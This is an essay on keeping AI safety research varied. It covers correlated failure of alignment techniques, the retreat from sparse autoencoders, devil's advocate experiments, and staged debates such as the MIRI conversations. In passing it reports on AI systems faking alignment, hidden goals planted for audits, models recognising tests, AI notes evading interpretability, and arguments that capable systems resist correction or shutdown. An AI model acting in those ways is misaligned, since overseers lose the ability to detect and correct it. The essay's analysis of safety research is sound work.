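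Companies already use some of these techniques because they are cheap and fit the normal way of training language models. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training models on human ratings. A similar technique uses ratings from an AI that follows written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform the supervisor.

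Dung and Mai think RLHF could fail under five of the seven conditions, all except high cost and collusion. They think the other two techniques could fail under the same five and under collusion. Anyone who used all three would therefore have much less protection than three techniques that failed independently would give. If researchers spread their work equally over the seven techniques, the effective number of techniques would be 7. If these three are counted as one, it falls to about 4.4.

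Other combinations look better. Debate could expose a system that only pretends to be aligned, but it is vulnerable to collusion. Representation engineering, which finds and alters the internal activity associated with a concept such as honesty, has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Dung and Mai identify only one condition that could make both fail, dangerous generalisation from training, and it threatens six of the seven techniques. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals. It would probably perform worse than ordinary systems for the foreseeable future.

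This is a set of judgments by two people, who call it exploratory. They are also inconsistent about iterated amplification, in which a person splits tasks among AI helpers and then trains them on the combined result. In their summary table they clear it of both deception and collusion, but in the discussion they say it may be prone to both.

Dung and Mai probably also overstate some of the overlap, because techniques under the same heading can fail for different reasons. RLHF breaks down once systems produce work that people can't judge. The two related techniques break down mainly if a new generation of AI is too far ahead of the last for the older model to supervise it. Slow, steady progress could therefore defeat RLHF and leave the other two working. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and control, which could catch a system whose training had failed.

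Different research agendas can still share weaknesses. Silva found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, while only about 1% study people and even fewer study systems in actual use. If scores on today's tests are a bad guide to how future systems will behave, researchers with quite different methods could all be wrong at once.

### How approaches leave the field

RLHF moved out of safety research because it succeeded. According to Delaney and colleagues, researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also made models more helpful. Companies had good commercial reasons to adopt it, since a chatbot that follows instructions and doesn't insult people is a better product. A keyword search for RLHF and closely related methods finds 25 papers from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025. Most of this work is now ordinary machine learning, and few people would call it an alignment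 agenda.

It's debatable whether this counts as a success for safety. Developers adopted RLHF because it works on current models, but researchers haven't shown that it would keep a far more capable system safe. Its absorption also distorts the counts, because including RLHF makes one method far larger than most of the others, while leaving it out makes safety research look more varied than the methods developers depend on.

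Other programmes ended because an organisation changed course. In 2024 MIRI, long the main centre of agent foundations research, moved from technical research to communications and policy. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, announced ten months earlier to work on supervising systems more capable than people. In neither case had anyone solved the problem or run an experiment that ruled out the approach.

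Researchers do fill some gaps. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on control up to July 2024, but the 2025 review listed people at all three companies as working on it. Delaney and colleagues also expected research on deliberately misaligned models, built to study deception, to progress slowly without outside funding, but Anthropic published prominent studies of misaligned behaviour in December 2024 and June 2025. These examples are encouraging, but both topics were already popular among safety researchers elsewhere, so we can infer less about whether companies would take up a little-known idea.

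### The rise and partial retreat of sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are the clearest recent case of safety researchers crowding into a method and then having second thoughts. They address a basic difficulty in interpretability. At any layer, a network's activity is a long list of numbers, *x*, and a single number in the list rarely stands for a single idea. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the list as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

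*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ

Here *b* is a constant, each *d*ᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, and *f*ᵢ(*x*) is how strongly that direction is present, which is never negative and usually zero. In the standard version, training minimises the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty, λΣ*f*ᵢ(*x*). With a larger λ, fewer directions are active at once, so they are easier to interpret, but the reconstruction is less accurate. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a direction most strongly and try to work out what it represents.

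This seemed to give reverse engineers the way they had wanted to list a model's concepts without deciding in advance what to look for. In May 2024 Anthropic applied it to one of its commercial models. Researchers made the model keep mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge by amplifying a single direction. Two months later Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large public collection of sparse autoencoders for its open models. The number of papers matching a search for mechanistic interpretability and its main tools rose from 125 in 2023 to 657 in 2025.

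In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that linear probes did better than a detector built from the dictionary at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. A linear probe, about the simplest kind of detector, learns one weight for each number in *x* from labelled examples and adds up the weighted numbers. Researchers had hoped that the dictionary-based detector would cope better with unfamiliar prompts because it would rely on meaningful concepts rather than accidental patterns in the training data. After the test, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and nine months later it moved away from ambitious reverse engineering more broadly.

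The main defence of sparse autoencoders is that this was the wrong test for them. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so somebody must already know which concept to look for, but a safety audit may need to find a goal that nobody has thought of. The test was strong evidence against using sparse autoencoders to detect familiar concepts, but much weaker evidence against using them to find unfamiliar ones.

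Some evidence supports this defence. In another Anthropic experiment from 2025, several teams had to discover a goal that their colleagues had deliberately trained into a model. Successful teams used techniques including sparse autoencoders, studying the model's behaviour and searching its training data. But this was one experiment with a planted goal, and the other techniques worked too.

Most researchers did not immediately follow Google DeepMind in moving away from sparse coding, the agenda built around these dictionaries. The 2025 review covers eight months after the negative result, and sparse coding still had 44 listings, second only to red-teaming. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), the entry for the more practical approach, lists only three outputs, one of which is the hidden-goal experiment. It estimates that 30 to 60 people work on that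 approach, compared with 50 to 100 on sparse coding. That estimate may be unreliable, because the review gives the same range and many of the same names for miscellaneous interpretability work.

By 2026 researchers were also pursuing the original aim with other tools. In May Anthropic published a method that turns a model's internal activity directly into readable text. Its staff had used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found signs that the model recognised it was being tested in 16% to 26% of benchmark transcripts, but in under 1% of real conversations. Dictionaries of directions were supposed to make this kind of discovery possible, but this result did not require one.

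Some of the effort on sparse autoencoders was probably wasted. Linear probes were old and easy to run, and researchers could have required sparse autoencoders to beat them before so many people joined in. But a negative result from a poor dictionary would have proved little, since defenders could have blamed the dictionary. Google DeepMind published its negative result only eight months after releasing Gemma Scope, and the people reporting it were among those who had put the most work into the method. Other groups kept going, so one team's result on one task didn't end the work for everyone, which is close to how transient diversity should work.

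The correction was possible because researchers could compare the two methods on the same task, which they can't do with interpretability and debate. The researchers who gave up on sparse autoencoders mostly moved to other kinds of interpretability, where they could use their skills and measure their progress. The field can therefore be quite good at dropping a weak method within an agenda and still have no reliable way to notice that too many people are working on that agenda.

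## Whether an assigned devil's advocate can replace a sincere dissenter

Researchers who can't measure rival agendas against each other depend on somebody objecting when too many people join the same one. Often nobody objects, either because everyone agrees or because the doubters keep quiet. A group can respond by appointing a critic at its next meeting, without recruiting anyone. Management researchers and psychologists have studied this remedy for more than fifty years and have mostly found that an appointed critic is better than none. But in experiments that compare appointed critics with people who really disagree, the sincere dissenters tend to be more effective.

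### How the two procedures work

The Catholic Church created the office of devil's advocate in 1587 to test candidates for sainthood, as the social psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). One official argued for the candidate, and the devil's advocate argued against, for example by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent.

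Organisations use a similar procedure. *Dialectical Approach*, a guide to group techniques, describes roughly these steps:

1. A manager proposes a plan.
2. An appointed critic studies it, looking for inconsistencies, inaccuracies and irrelevant material.
3. The critic writes a report, or confronts the manager in a meeting while the main decision makers watch.
4. The decision makers settle what to do with the plan.

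Dialectical inquiry takes more work because somebody has to write a second plan. Knowledge Jump's *Dialectics Decision Making (Socratic Method)* gives a general version:

1. The group states the problem.
2. Members produce two or more competing proposals.
3. They identify the assumptions behind each one, including those that nobody has stated.
4. Subgroups argue for the different proposals.
5. The whole group meets again and picks one proposal, finds a compromise or writes a new one.

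Suppose a funder plans to spend most of next year's budget on interpretability, on the assumption that neural networks contain structure people can read. A devil's advocate would ask how good the evidence for that structure is and what the spending would produce if the structure didn't exist. A subgroup doing dialectical inquiry would assume it doesn't exist and draw up a second budget for methods that don't need it, such as debate, so that the funder could compare the two.

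Cosier (1981) regarded this second plan as the fundamental difference between the procedures and questioned whether it was necessary, since a devil's advocate might expose hidden assumptions just as well with less effort. That suggestion is reasonable if the aim is to make a better decision about the first plan, but it is less helpful to a group that worries it has too few plans. Even with dialectical inquiry, though, people may build the rival plan from ideas they already had.

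### Why appointing a critic might work

People often keep their disagreement to themselves. Research cited in *The Role of the Dissenting Voter on Jury Deliberation Online* found that some real jurors voted with the majority while privately preferring a different verdict. The same article notes that people conform much less to a mistaken majority if even one other person dissents. Appointing a junior researcher as critic makes it less risky for them to attack the boss's agenda, because criticism is then part of their job. Cosier et al. recommend both procedures to managers partly because people tend to assume that meetings should end in agreement.

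An appointed critic may also help before the meeting starts. An essay in Time describes academic discussants, whose job is to criticise a colleague's paper in public. Researchers who know a discussant is coming look for the holes in their own work first. An experiment that starts with the discussion would miss this benefit.

An assigned devil's advocate may do the job badly, because people find it hard to argue for something they don't believe. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract, adds that an advocate has little to gain from beating the majority and may make only a token effort. Nemeth argues that listeners have little reason to engage with someone who is playing a part, since they can't persuade that person to change position.

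Whether a group should appoint a critic therefore depends partly on how often its real dissenters speak. Suppose a sincere objection improves a decision by 10 points, and the same objection from a devil's advocate, who objects at every meeting, improves it by 4. If the sincere dissenter speaks up in only 30% of meetings, the average gain is 3 points, and the group would do better with an advocate. Above 40%, the sincere dissenter is better. These numbers are invented, but they show why a comparison of the two kinds of objection should include how often each is made.

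### Appointed critics against no critics

Much of the early research was about company strategy. In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with a consensus approach, in which group members sought agreement and nobody was assigned to oppose the plan. Both procedures led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. However, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more eager to keep working together.

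*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared groups' recommendations and assumptions with the quality of their individual members' work. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry did significantly better than their average member, but consensus groups did not. This is a low standard, because a group could meet it by copying its best member. The consensus groups had the same opportunity, so their failure to meet it is still a useful warning about consensus.

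Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments also supports devil's advocacy. As De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise it, individuals who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who didn't. This result may not carry over to meetings, because a person who reads or hears an objection alone doesn't have to defend a position in front of colleagues.

There is also some doubt about why devil's advocate procedures help. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, accept that the procedures improve decisions but point out that they also give a discussion more structure. A group that has to list its assumptions and go through them in order might do better even if nobody disagreed. To separate the effect of dissent from that of structure, an experimenter would need a comparison group with an equally orderly procedure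 but no appointed opposition.

Researchers haven't settled whether dialectical inquiry or a devil's advocate works better. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviews 52 studies from the fifty years after the first famous study of dialectical inquiry. Case studies and field studies in organisations favoured dialectical inquiry, while experiments favoured the devil's advocate. The experiments mostly involved students, while the field studies involved practising managers. Fjermestad also notes that the field studies involved real leadership, which the experiments lacked, and that results depended on whether people took an active part.

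The field results are encouraging about getting groups to produce alternatives, but hard to interpret. Executives who set aside time to build a rival strategy presumably want the exercise to succeed, and nobody can know what the company would have decided without it. Experiments have problems too. Schweiger and Finger (1984) found signs that the order in which people saw the material could affect the results, and questioned how earlier experimenters had set up both procedures.

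Some later results also contradicted earlier ones. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) describes two experiments in which business students and experienced managers ran companies in a simulation game. Dialectical inquiry left their companies better placed for the long term than either devil's advocacy or consensus. They were also most satisfied with it, contrary to earlier findings. A simulation game lets people see some of the consequences of a plan, which may make building a rival plan feel less tedious.

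### Nemeth's scripted dissenters

None of those comparisons included a person who sincerely disagreed. Nemeth had doubted devil's advocates for years, and in 1998 she and three graduate students at Berkeley began an experiment to compare them with sincere dissenters. Participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and communicated by computer. They discussed how much compensation to award in a personal injury case, choosing among eight bands, the lowest "$1 to $75,000" and the highest "over $525,000". Everyone initially favoured less than $150,000.

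The researchers had written in advance the messages that each participant received from three supposed colleagues. Two of the colleagues always agreed with the participant. The third also agreed in some groups, but in others argued for high compensation, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were worded the same in both cases. Afterwards participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers sorted these by whether they were original and which side they supported.

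People who faced a sincere dissenter came up with the most thoughts of their own, split fairly evenly between the two sides. Those who faced a devil's advocate came up with more thoughts in favour of the view they already held. Nemeth concluded that the advocate had led them to convince themselves they were right all along, which psychologists call bolstering.

This is a problem for devil's advocacy, which is meant to make people consider the other side. But the difference Nemeth describes most clearly is between an advocate and a sincere dissenter. The results are weaker evidence that a group with an advocate ends up more stubborn than a group with no critic. The thoughts people list also may not match what they decide, since someone might think up several defences of a plan, find them all weak and change the plan.

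A second experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested what ideas people could come up with. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds. In every group that had a dissenter, an accomplice of the researchers typed the same scripted objections. Some of these groups believed the objections were sincere. In the others, the dissenter was a devil's advocate whose own opinion was unknown, known to match the majority's, or known to match the position she argued.

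Participants then wrote down as many solutions to the problem as they could. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions. None of the three devil's advocates made a significant difference to the number or quality of solutions, including the one who was known to believe what she was saying. The only difference between her and the sincere dissenter was that she had been asked to play devil's advocate. Both held the same opinion and used the same words, and everybody knew what they thought.

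Surprisingly, giving the official role of devil's advocate to someone who already disagreed removed the benefit of her dissent in this experiment. An organisation therefore may not get the advantages of both by appointing a sincere dissenter to the role. Nemeth's explanation is that listeners see courage in someone who volunteers a sincere objection and start to wonder whether they might be wrong, but they treat an official objection as a performance even when they know it is sincere.

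This experiment is more relevant to AI safety than most because it counted new options. But a solution to a management problem can be a single sentence, while a research agenda takes years to work out. The participants also wrote their lists individually after the discussion, so the result doesn't show that the groups would have developed better plans together.

Using a script also affects the comparison. A real devil's advocate would probably argue less well than someone who believes the argument, so giving both the same wording may make the advocate look more effective than they would be. But the script also guaranteed that the sincere dissenter would speak up in all eight rounds, when many would have given up after two or never started. The experiment therefore shows what happens if sincere dissenters speak, but it did not test how to get them to speak.

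### Groups whose members really disagree

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey let groups argue without a script in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002). They recruited 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations and put them in groups of three. In some groups all the members already favoured the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Half the conditions also included an assigned devil's advocate, so the study could test real disagreement and the assigned role separately and together.

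Researchers measured how strongly groups favoured information that supported their preferred option when choosing what to read. A group that favours debate as a safety method, for instance, might ask for five papers in which debate worked and one in which it failed. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to prevent this one-sided search. Confidence was an important part of the explanation, because groups that feel sure of their choice have little reason to look for evidence against it.

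A more balanced search doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision. To test whether it does, experimenters need a task with a right answer, such as a hidden profile, in which group members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each of them holds alone. Stasser and Titus introduced the task in 1985. When every member had all the facts, 83% of their groups chose the best option, but when the facts were divided up, only 18% did.

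Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues used a hidden-profile task in which three-person groups chose a pilot for an airline. Of the four candidates, C had seven strengths and three weaknesses, while A, B and D each had four strengths and six weaknesses. Each group member saw only part of this information. All three members knew A's four strengths, but each knew a different two of A's six weaknesses, so A, like B and D, appeared to have four strengths and two weaknesses. Each member knew all three of C's weaknesses but only three of C's strengths.

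A person with only one of these partial lists would usually pick the wrong candidate, and in a pretest only 11% chose C. The researchers asked participants for their individual choices, used these to form groups, and told the groups that their combined information would reveal one clearly best candidate. The study produced usable results from 135 groups.

| Members' views before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
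|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and nobody favoured C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one member favoured C | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Groups whose members disagreed but all initially favoured wrong candidates chose the right one 26% of the time, compared with 7% for groups that began by agreeing on the same wrong candidate. If disagreement had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear about 4% of the time, so the evidence that mistaken dissent helps is suggestive. Picking one of the four candidates at random would have been right 25% of the time, so groups with mistaken dissenters did about as well as guessing. Having one member who favoured the right candidate made much more difference.

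Groups that disagreed at the start talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed. They mentioned 71% of the available facts instead of 54%, and spent less of the discussion repeating facts that everyone already knew or that supported the speaker's preference. One group that agreed from the start mentioned no facts. Its members compared preferences, found they matched and chose the wrong pilot. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that disagreement helped by getting people to talk more about C, the best candidate, whether or not anyone had preferred C at the start.

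Groups with one dissenter were right about as often as groups in which all three members disagreed. This suggests that a small committee may not need a representative of every school of thought. The result may not apply to a department of fifty, where one dissenter is a much smaller share of the group.

The researchers formed groups according to what people had already chosen, so they couldn't assign everybody at random. People who saw through the misleading information and picked C may also have been better at arguing. In the original study by Stasser and Titus, disagreement didn't help. They tried to create groups with pairs of members on opposing sides, and 12% of those groups found the answer, against 24% of groups meant to agree. Their method often failed to produce the intended disagreement, which may explain the result. It is also possible that two factions of equal size hold to their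 positions, whereas a lone dissenter makes everyone think.

### Why more discussion isn't always enough

An assigned critic can also help with a hidden profile. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but also had more personal conflict. Waddell and colleagues warned that this conflict could make a good decision harder to carry out, and recommended the technique only for teams already used to constructive criticism. They thought the benefit might shrink if the best option was harder to find.

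This undercuts one of the main arguments for devil's advocacy, that people won't get angry at someone who is only playing a role. Annoying people could also do the advocate more harm in a small research field than in a one-off experiment. A student who annoys two strangers may never see them again, while an AI safety researcher may later need a reference or a grant from the people at the meeting.

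Sharing facts in a discussion doesn't guarantee that anyone will use them. *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making* (2006) reports that groups following an advocacy procedure discussed more information than groups that talked freely. With practice, they brought up more of the facts that only one member knew, but their decisions did not improve significantly.

Klocke (2007) offers a possible explanation in *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*. He taught groups about two common mistakes, dwelling on facts everyone knows and favouring one's initial choice, and had them do an exercise to see the mistakes for themselves. Trained groups discussed more information and favoured their initial choices less, but did not make better decisions. Real disagreement did improve decisions among groups without the training.

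In Klocke's study, members who disagreed were more one-sided in what they said but fairer in how they judged the information they heard. Better decisions were associated with this private judgment, not with the content of the discussion. If Klocke is right, a chair can't tell whether dissent is working by counting the objections at a meeting. A devil's advocate can ensure that a weakness in an agenda is mentioned, but the other members also have to change how much weight they give it. Nemeth's first experiment suggests that they are less likely to do so when the objector is playing a role.

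### Adding a role to real disagreement

An assigned devil's advocate may be more useful alongside sincere dissent than in place of it. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to keep putting money into a failing course of action. Participants first said how they would divide money between two alternatives. The researchers then formed three-person groups whose members either agreed or disagreed, appointed a devil's advocate in some of the groups, and watched them make a series of decisions.

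Groups were less inclined to escalate when their members disagreed and they also had a devil's advocate. Perhaps the procedure gave members who already had doubts a regular occasion to voice them. A group whose members all wanted the same thing would have had fewer doubts to voice. If so, a formal challenge could help a laboratory whose staff privately disagree about its safety agenda, but it would help much less in one that has hired only people who believe in that agenda.

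That seems to conflict with Nemeth's finding that an official role made sincere dissent less effective, but the two experiments tested different things. Nemeth and colleagues compared one dissenter with and without the role, and counted new solutions. Greitemeyer and colleagues added the role to groups that already contained real disagreement, and measured whether people held on to a losing option. A group can get better at abandoning bad investments without thinking of any good ones. Greitemeyer and colleagues also discuss whether the groups behaved rationally, since it isn't always right to stop investing after a loss.

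When deciding whether to renew a large grant, an AI safety funder could reasonably appoint a critic and make sure the panel also includes someone who really has doubts. When looking for new agendas, it would probably do better to let a sincere dissenter speak without making the objection a formal part of the meeting.

### Choosing an answer and finding a new one

Many of the results that seem to conflict come from experiments that compared and measured different things. Groups with a devil's advocate generally do better than groups with no opposition when the task is to judge a plan or choose among options. They do worse than groups with a sincere dissenter when the measure is how openly people think or how many solutions they come up with.

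Far more experiments have measured how people choose among options they are given. A recent example is *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), a hidden-profile experiment in which 1,475 people worked in groups to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) identifies the same gap in newer work that uses a language model as devil's advocate, where most studies use tasks with verifiable answers.

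Some decisions in AI safety are fairly similar to a hidden profile, in which the facts a group needs are split among its members. Suppose one member of a grant panel knows that a method failed at a laboratory last year, another knows that the applicant has fixed the fault, and a third knows that a cheaper method now does the same job. Together they know enough to make a good decision if they share what they know, and disagreement might help them do so.

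Choosing an agenda is harder because much of the relevant evidence doesn't exist yet. A panel can't find out whether AI safety via debate will work on far more capable systems by pooling what its members know, because none of them has the answer. Somebody has to do the research, and a person who really thinks the field is wrong may spend five years building the alternative and collecting evidence for it, while a devil's advocate goes back after the meeting to the agenda everyone else favours. An hour-long experiment can't measure this advantage of sincere dissent.

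Stubborn researchers help in Zollman-style simulations for the same reason. No group experiment described here lasted long enough to test whether sincere dissent in one meeting leads to more varied research years later. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) followed middle managers over time in a laboratory. But a company's planning staff answer to one employer, while researchers who disagree can leave and set up elsewhere.

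*Conflict in intensive care units*, a review of disagreement in medicine, notes that meta-analyses of working teams find only a weak overall link between disagreement about the task and team performance. The link is stronger when disagreement doesn't turn personal, when the team is senior, and when researchers measure the quality of one decision instead of the team's overall output. For a research field, overall output matters most, so the weaker link is the relevant one.

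### Finding people who disagree

If sincere dissent is better, a group can get it by choosing members who already hold different views. Random selection works reasonably well if opinion is divided. Suppose 80% of researchers favour an agenda and the rest doubt it. A randomly chosen panel of five has about a 33% chance of including no doubters, and a panel of ten has about an 11% chance. If 95% favour the agenda, the chance for a panel of five rises to about 77%. Organisers then have to seek out a doubter, which gets harder as the field approaches full agreement.

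Anyone seeking sincere dissenters should look for people with different opinions, which different backgrounds don't guarantee. Nemeth made this point in an interview with Ilaria Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. Her example was a president's cabinet, whose members may differ in sex and ethnicity but were chosen for loyalty and similar politics. An AI safety panel could likewise include people from four countries who all learned the subject from the same mentors.

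The Catholic Church abolished the traditional office of devil's advocate in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited a sincere opponent, the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had already called her a fraud. The Church heard his argument against her and decided that it was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that Hitchens improved the Church's scrutiny of the evidence, but there is no way to check, and an institution can also invite a famous critic just so that it looks thorough.

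When no sincere dissenter is available, the nearest substitute Nemeth described to Schlitz is a practice at the investment firm Finchwood Capital. After its staff have decided to buy a stock, they spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, and then answer questions about it. Nemeth thinks this works better than brief role-play because the writers have to take the opposing case seriously enough to start doubting themselves. She offered no experiment to support this. A fairly easy one would be to give some research teams an hour with a devil's advocate and others a week to write the case against their own agenda, and then count how many new projects each team proposed.

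## What red teams, staged debates and paid criticism have changed

The experiments with assigned and sincere dissenters mostly lasted about an hour, and the decision rarely had consequences for participants. Intelligence services, AI safety researchers and funders have tried organised criticism on plans they meant to carry out. There is a fair amount of evidence that such criticism can change people's confidence in an agenda, some that it can change the agenda itself, and very little that it can lead someone to start a new one.

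### Red teams in intelligence services

Israeli military intelligence could see Egyptian and Syrian forces gathering before the two countries attacked on 6 October 1973. Its analysts believed that Egypt wouldn't go to war until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria wouldn't attack alone.

The service then set up a devil's advocate office, staffed by experienced officers whom other analysts respect. They write papers against the prevailing assessment and examine dangerous possibilities even when nobody thinks them likely. Their papers go straight to the head of military intelligence and other senior decision makers, so the analysts being criticised can't block them.

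It is hard to say how well the office works, because nobody can count the surprises it has prevented. The office did not prevent the failure of October 2023, when Israeli intelligence did not expect a large attack by Hamas. A critic with direct access to leaders can show them an alternative, but they may still prefer the familiar view.

In 1976 the CIA tried something closer to dialectical inquiry. Its director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outside experts, known as Team B, write a rival assessment of Soviet strategic forces using the agency's secret evidence. Two panels studied technical questions about missiles and air defences. The third, led by the historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet aims. Most of its members already thought the CIA was too relaxed about the Soviet threat.

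Pipes's panel concluded that the CIA had badly underestimated Soviet ambitions. When it found no evidence of an advanced system for detecting submarines, it suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed one secretly. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 of a new bomber by early 1984, roughly twice the real number. A Senate committee later criticised the choice of members because they represented only part of the range of opinion.

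Team B's members sincerely disagreed with the majority and built a complete alternative, both of which seem to help, judging by the group experiments. But nobody was assigned to attack that alternative. An AI safety funder who asked a known opponent of interpretability to review it would have the same problem, unless someone else examined what the opponent wanted to fund instead.

Formal evaluations of these methods are scarce. In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, looked at a small sample of American intelligence reports and found that those using structured techniques considered a wider range of outcomes. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the reports were more accurate.

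### The MIRI conversations

From September 2021, MIRI staged a series of written debates in a chatroom between its cofounder Eliezer Yudkowsky and researchers who were more hopeful about alignment. It published the transcripts almost unedited.

The first debate was with Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI. Yudkowsky's argument went roughly like this:

1. To stop anyone else from building a catastrophic AI, people would need a powerful system to do something drastic.
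2. A plan that ambitious will succeed only if the system can get round the obstacles it meets.
3. People who try to switch the system off or change its goals are also obstacles.
4. The ability that makes the plan work will therefore tend to make the system resist correction.

Ngo doubted that such an abstract account of planning could predict much about real systems. He expected narrower AI to surpass people at many kinds of scientific research, and he was optimistic about training systems on limited tasks.

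Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how suddenly powerful AI would arrive. Christiano expected developers to build it by steadily scaling up existing methods. Yudkowsky thought the decisive advance would probably take people by surprise and lead very quickly to systems that could save or destroy the world. This matters for choosing an agenda because gradual progress would give researchers more chances to test their methods on weaker systems first.

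Nobody seems to have changed sides. In the closing discussion, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations AMA Discussion*, Ngo said that further debate was probably not the most productive way to engage with Yudkowsky's worldview. He thought it would be better to understand the view well enough to reach its conclusions independently, then look for clearer explanations of them. Rohin Shah, of DeepMind, said he tried to find flaws in his own proposals but usually didn't ask Yudkowsky to, because he disagreed with Yudkowsky's diagnoses.

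The debates did contribute to one new proposal. Partly in response to the first debate, Steven Byrnes, who wasn't one of the debaters, wrote a post on corrigibility, the property of letting people correct or shut down an AI system. He sketched how to build such a system and asked readers to tell him if the approach was fundamentally doomed. The sketch has many open problems and is much less than a research agenda, but it shows that a debate can be useful to its readers even if the debaters don't change their minds.

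*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) turned one disagreement into a test of whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. If an AI won gold, someone who had trusted the two equally would have some reason to give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano, since he had thought the result twice as likely. If none did, they would have reason to give Christiano only about 10% more weight than Yudkowsky, because a 92% chance of no gold is not much higher than an 84% chance.

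In 2025 systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the result revealed little about AI progress, because the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. But Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal would raise his estimate of the chance of a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%.

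He had also warned that the question had little bearing on the deeper dispute, and the two could not find a better one to bet on. The transcripts run to nearly 200,000 words but yielded only one clean test. It was about how fast AI would improve, which is only indirectly relevant to which safety agenda would work.

### Conjecture's discussions and the employers who refused

At the end of 2022 Conjecture tried to repeat the exercise with more people. It invited independent researchers and researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund (another funder), MIRI and Christiano's nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The participants would write to each other in a private channel for about two hours. The default topic was how hard alignment is. A moderator, when one was available, would help them find the points on which their disagreement depended.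 Participants could edit the transcript or veto its publication.

One independent researcher and people from ARC, DeepMind and OpenAI agreed to take part. Conjecture prepared to publish two discussions, with Christiano and John Wentworth. OpenAI strongly advised its researcher not to publish, so Conjecture dropped that transcript. Anthropic's staff didn't take part, saying their company was very strict about public communication.

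Conjecture at first gave the impression that employers had caused most of the refusals. The DeepMind participant replied that DeepMind had not really discouraged open discussion, and that Conjecture still had to tidy up the transcript. Conjecture then admitted that it had overgeneralised. The people it approached at Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund and MIRI hadn't been interested. Employers were therefore the reason Anthropic was absent and the OpenAI discussion stayed private, but they don't account for the whole shortfall.

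Even so, those two losses matter a lot, because laboratories decide what many safety researchers work on. A public debate without their staff leaves out some of the people whose change of mind would have the most effect. Conjecture paused the project because it took a lot of time and met so much resistance. Conjecture also thought it lacked the standing to attract enough people, and encouraged someone with higher status to try.

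The discussion with Christiano shows that the project could have offered objections that suggest experiments. Such objections can improve an agenda even if neither debater changes their overall view. Christiano's opponent, from Conjecture, worried that AI systems allowed to keep notes outside the network could escape interpretability tools that look only inside it. He also worried that developers might end up training systems to defeat the tools. Christiano thought researchers could test for this second problem in advance.

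### Soares's critique and the replies

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022), Nate Soares of MIRI asked whether each of a long list of plans would survive a "sharp left turn". By this he meant a point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not.

One plan was to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares replied that developers would first need to make truthfulness survive the sharp left turn, which was the problem they had started with. He thought at least nine approaches assumed the problem away or hoped to avoid it. In his view, about three lines of work supported by MIRI and one or two others, such as Wentworth's work on abstractions, addressed part of it.

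Soares complained that most of the field's variety lay in parts of the problem he considered less important. He wasn't asking everyone to join his favourite agenda. He had worked on the problem himself for a few years and failed, and he didn't expect Wentworth's agenda to succeed either. But he said he would be much more hopeful if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly uncorrelated agendas of that kind.

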